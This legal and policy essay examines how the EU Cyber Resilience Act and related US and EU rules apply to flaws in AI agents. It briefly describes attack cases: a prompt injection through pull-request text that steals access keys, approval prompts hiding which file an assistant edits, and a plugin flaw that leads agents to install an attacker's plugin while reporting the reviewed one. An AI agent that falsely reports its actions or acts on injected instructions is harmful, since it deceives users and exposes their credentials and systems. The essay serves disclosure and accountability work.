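Suppose a vendor learns at 10:00 on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in its agent, and releases a fix ten days later. The early warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday, the notification by 10:00 on Thursday, and the final report 14 days after the fix, which is 24 days after the vendor learned of the attacks. If no complete fix exists, as with prompt injection, a mitigation such as switching off a tool starts the 14-day period. A vendor that provides neither a fix nor a mitigation never has to file a final report, although the response team can ask for interim reports.

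An incident is severe if it threatens important data or functions, or could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. The tampered release of Amazon Q in 2025 would probably have qualified, even though a syntax error kept its instructions from running.

The deadlines depend on when the vendor becomes "aware". *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, explains that awareness begins when an initial assessment gives a reasonable degree of certainty. A vendor that leaves a customer's complaint unread for three weeks might therefore claim that the 24-hour period had not started. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission wants "aware" read consistently with EU guidelines on personal data breaches. Those guidelines call for prompt investigation, which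 should limit this tactic.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it, though the Act sets no fixed deadline. If the manufacturer doesn't do this in good time, the response team may inform users itself. Reports to authorities usually stay confidential, as Werry and colleagues explain. Once a fix is available, ENISA adds publicly known vulnerabilities to a European database, with the manufacturer's agreement. Filing a report does not by itself increase the manufacturer's liability, so manufacturers have one less reason not to report.

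A transitional rule could leave many attacks on agents unreported. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer need not report a vulnerability if it knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. A vendor could argue that prompt injection is a single, long-known vulnerability and never report an injection attack. A better reading would treat each missing safeguard, such as a tool that sends mail without approval, as a separate vulnerability. The vendor would then have to report the first known attack on each.

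### The reporting platform's first months

ENISA opened its reporting platform on the day the reporting duty began. Markovic writes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) that the first version was only in English and could not accept automated reports, so staff had to fill in a web form for each event. A manufacturer that chooses the wrong country's response team may have to submit the report again.

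A foreign agent vendor can find it difficult to work out which country's team to report to. If it has no main establishment, authorised representative, importer or distributor in the EU, it must report to the team in the member state where it has the most users. If people can download its agent without an account, the vendor may not know which member state that is.

ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* lists an upgrade on 20 October but doesn't give the number of reports received. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028. The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports. It also doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so a regulator would need the manufacturer's own records to check whether it met the 24-hour limit.

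### Repairs and support from December 2027

The Act's annex, reproduced at cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. During the support period, they must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. These updates must be separate from new features where technically feasible. GitHub combined a fix for Copilot's approval prompts with other changes in November 2026, and under this rule it would have to release the fix separately if that were technically feasible. Where automatic updates are suitable, they must be on by default, and users must be able to postpone them or opt out.

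Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity and the remedy. It can wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would be too dangerous. This duty would end much of the silent patching that the reporting duty allows, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to disclose a flaw that has no update.

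The support period must be at least five years, or the product's expected life if that is shorter. Many agent vendors will probably claim a shorter life because their products change so quickly. A vendor may also limit some fixes to the latest version if customers can upgrade for free and without spending more on their hardware and software. A bank that has pinned an older version would have to upgrade to get those fixes, and the Act doesn't mention the cost of testing the new version.

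Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are largely exempt from the repair duties unless the vendor substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty still applies to them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an update may be a substantial modification if it changes data flows or adds outside connections in ways the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. Agent vendors often add tools and connectors, so few agents are likely to stay exempt for long. But Orrick notes that modifying an older product does not bring all of it under the Act. An old approval prompt might remain exempt while a new tool beside it has to comply.

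From December 2027, manufacturers must also check the components they build into their products, report any flaws to the components' maintainers and share any fix they write. For now, a vendor must report a flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in the vendor's own product. If attackers exploit a faulty library in one agent, vendors of other agents that use the library do not have to report anything.

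Volunteers who publish free software are mostly outside the Act. A company that gives software away can still count as a manufacturer if it uses the software to earn money from another service. The Gemini CLI is open source, but it gives people access to models that Google charges for, so Google would probably count as its manufacturer. Foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties as "stewards" and don't face fines. Their duties include reporting from December 2027.

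Article 64 caps fines for manufacturers at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a vendor with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €250 million. The article takes effect with the rest of the Act, 15 months after the reporting duty, so vendors face no EU fine for failing to report during that period.

Authorities will also be able to order corrective measures, withdrawals and recalls. In the Act, a recall means getting the product back from its users, which makes little sense for a downloaded agent. A corrective measure is closer to the free repair in an American vehicle recall.

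### Installed agents and browser-only agents

The Commission's non-binding guidance of 27 July 2026 largely settles which agents the Act covers. Under the guidance, the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own side, but not software they only access remotely, unless that software supports a covered product. Accounts of the guidance's status differ. Orrick describes it as adopted, while cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* says that formal adoption awaits the translations.

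The vendor's servers count as part of a product if they pass a three-part test. The processing must happen at a distance, the product must need it to perform one of its functions, and the manufacturer must have developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. As a result, agents that do the same work can fall on different sides of the line. Take an agent that sorts a user's email:

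| How the vendor supplies it | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A web page only | No |
| A browser extension | Yes, and the vendor's servers if the extension needs them |
| A phone app with a model on the vendor's servers | Yes, including the servers |
| A web page and a phone app that share the same servers | The app and the servers, yes; the web page alone, probably not |
| An installed program that uses another company's model | The program, yes; the model's servers, probably not |

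Under the last row, vendors that use the same model may have different reporting duties. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model behind it, so the model's servers are probably part of the product. When Cursor's customers use the same model, it runs on servers that Cursor didn't develop, so it is probably outside Cursor's product. If attackers exploit a weakness in the model itself, Anthropic may have to report it for Claude Code, while Cursor could argue that the weakness is not in its product.

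Hosted agents are easy to update, which is a good reason to give them different repair rules. It doesn't justify different notice rules, because a customer whose key has leaked needs to know whichever kind of agent leaked it.

Vendors could respond by moving functions from an installed program to a website. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) warns that this may bring them under other EU rules, notably NIS2, the directive on network security. NIS2 requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to report significant incidents, so they would still not have to report a serious flaw that nobody has exploited.

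### Three cases under the Act

On the facts that researchers have published, none of the three main cases in the earlier sections would require a report if it arose today, because a researcher's demonstration does not count as active exploitation.

| Case | Is it a covered product? | Published evidence of attacks | Owed now | Owed after December 2027, if the repair duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
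| Comment and Control | Probably the Anthropic and Google tools; less clearly GitHub's hosted agent | No known theft from a real project | No report | A remedy, and publication once there is a security update |
| GhostApproval | Yes, all six coding assistants | None when ITPro reported on it | No report | A prompt fix and a public description of it |
| Plugin4Shell | Yes, all four agents | The researchers' own tests | No report | A prompt fix and a public description of it |

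In Comment and Control, outsiders could steal a project's access keys through the text of a proposed change. Anthropic's and Google's tools run in the customer's workflow, but often on machines that the customer rents from GitHub. A vendor could argue that these machines aren't on the "user's side", but renting a computer shouldn't change who operates the software. GitHub's agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so the Act would cover it only if it supports an installed product such as an editor extension.

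After December 2027, the warning about prompt injection in Anthropic's documentation would help the company less, because a manufacturer must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. People can be expected to run a code reviewer on strangers' code. According to Orrick, a manufacturer that cannot adequately reduce a risk may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For a code reviewer, that could mean keeping secret keys away from the agent, but GitHub was still looking for a way to restrict the exposure. Without a security update, GitHub would have no duty to publish anything, even though its customers needed advice.

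In GhostApproval, approval prompts hid which file an assistant was about to change, or came too late. Anthropic rejected the report because the attack was outside its threat model. The Act's definition of a vulnerability has no exception for attacks that the vendor chose not to defend against, so a regulator could disagree. Augment and Windsurf, which had announced no fix by July, would have to explain the delay.

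The Plugin4Shell flaw could cause agents to install an attacker's plugin while reporting that they had installed the reviewed version. Anthropic fixed the flaw but didn't mention it in the release notes, an omission that would breach the duty to publish. Google declined to fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. The reporting duty continues after support ends, so if attackers used the flaw in 2028, Google would have to report it.

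Whether Google would also have to repair the program depends on the support period. Google had stopped serving individual users in June 2026, about a year after releasing it. If people could reasonably have expected to use the program for five years, refusing a small repair would be hard to defend. Google might reply that customers can move to its Antigravity products. However, the Act's latest-version rule applies to later versions of the same product, and it is unclear whether a program with a different name qualifies.

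### Whether certification suits agents

Under the Act, a manufacturer assesses its product before sale and declares that it meets the requirements. Critics argue that this approach assumes people find flaws slowly, a product's exploitable flaws can be known on the day of sale, attacks are rare enough to notice, and repairs keep pace with discoveries. AI tools weaken all four assumptions. An agent that resists every known attack in December may fail against one discovered in January, even if nobody has changed the agent. The vendor may also have replaced the agent's model by then.

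The categories also fit agents poorly. Most products need only the manufacturer's own assessment, but browsers are on a list of "important" products with stricter procedures. An agent built as a browser could therefore face a stricter assessment than a coding agent that can run any command on the user's computer.

The Act requires the manufacturer to keep its risk assessment up to date and test the product regularly throughout the support period. Under the guidance, repeating the same tests is not enough if new threats have appeared. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but only of the aspects it affects. A vendor that tests each new model against current attacks could comply without stopping work for months.

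This answers the objection that the assessment becomes outdated, but the reporting duty still depends on someone noticing the attack. The MONAI Label attack showed that attackers' agents can break in within minutes, so a report within 24 hours would mainly help later victims. The rules on modification could also discourage useful repairs. Addleshaw Goddard says that even a security update can be a substantial modification if it introduces risks the manufacturer did not foresee. The best repair for an agent may be to reroute its data through an isolated tool, so vendors should plan for such changes in their first risk assessment.

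The Act also doesn't say how much resistance to prompt injection is enough. Technical standards could specify this, and a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, no such standard was available for any product by 27 July 2026, but the two core standards were expected by the end of October.

### Incident laws in Europe and the United States

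The EU's AI Act and two American state laws require reports about AI incidents:

| Law | Who reports | Reportable event | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
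| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

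An amendment called the Digital Omnibus set the later AI Act dates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The December 2027 date applies to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that ranks job candidates would normally be high-risk, but an ordinary coding assistant would not.

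The AI Act also requires a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The Act's definition of a recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling it, so it suits software better than the Cyber Resilience Act's. When both laws apply, a product counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's and its declaration shows this.

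SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines critical safety incidents narrowly. They include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Stealing a company's access keys through a coding assistant would not normally qualify. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model has no duty to report under either state law, even if the fault is in its harness.

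### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires member states to let people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even if people use it only over the internet, so it covers the web-only agents that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out.

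A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control, even if an attacker also contributed to the harm. If the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective. Breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's repair rules could therefore make a customer's claim easier to prove.

The directive covers only some of the harm that agents do. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Suppose an attacker makes an agent delete a family's photographs and copy an accounting firm's client files. The family could claim if restoring the photographs costs money, but the firm would have to rely on its contract or another law. The threat of compensation gives vendors a reason to fix flaws, but the directive doesn't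 require vendors to disclose them.

### Federal measures in the United States

Federal policy focuses more on the flaws that AI finds than on flaws in AI products. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The order also gives the government up to 30 days of early access to the most capable models under a voluntary framework. *Policy Pulse* points out that the order doesn't specify how to report the flaws these models find to the people who need to fix them. The order also doesn't require vendors to disclose flaws in their own agents.

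The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have adapted the national vulnerability systems to AI and created a database for voluntary incident reports, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue under federal product liability law for harm that defective AI systems have already caused. Neither bill would create a general duty for agent vendors to warn customers about an unexploited flaw.

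### The SAFE proposal

The industry has proposed a voluntary scheme that fits agents better in some respects. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft from the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 120 members include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Members would report certain near misses, as well as cases in which an AI system accesses another organisation's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised.

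A member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate" and an update on repairs within 90 days. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing an environment was simulated is no excuse. SAFE would therefore cover the 2026 break-ins during security tests, which do not fit well under the Cyber Resilience Act.

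SAFE would still miss most of what a vulnerability law should cover. Researchers demonstrated the Comment and Control, GhostApproval and Plugin4Shell flaws, so these would be reportable only if SAFE counted them as near misses. Companies could also decline to join, and government agencies would take part only as observers, with no power to order a repair or a public warning. A member could cite the words "when appropriate" to keep an embarrassing incident private.

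The draft offers no legal protection to companies that report, so a company that sends SAFE a frank account of a break-in might later have that account used against it in court. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows the model of NASA's aviation safety reporting system and compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder. But pilots who report to NASA promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, and airlines carry flight recorders because the law requires them.

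SAFE's evidence rules would still be useful. Members would have to keep the prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials involved in an incident, which would also help them work out whom to notify.
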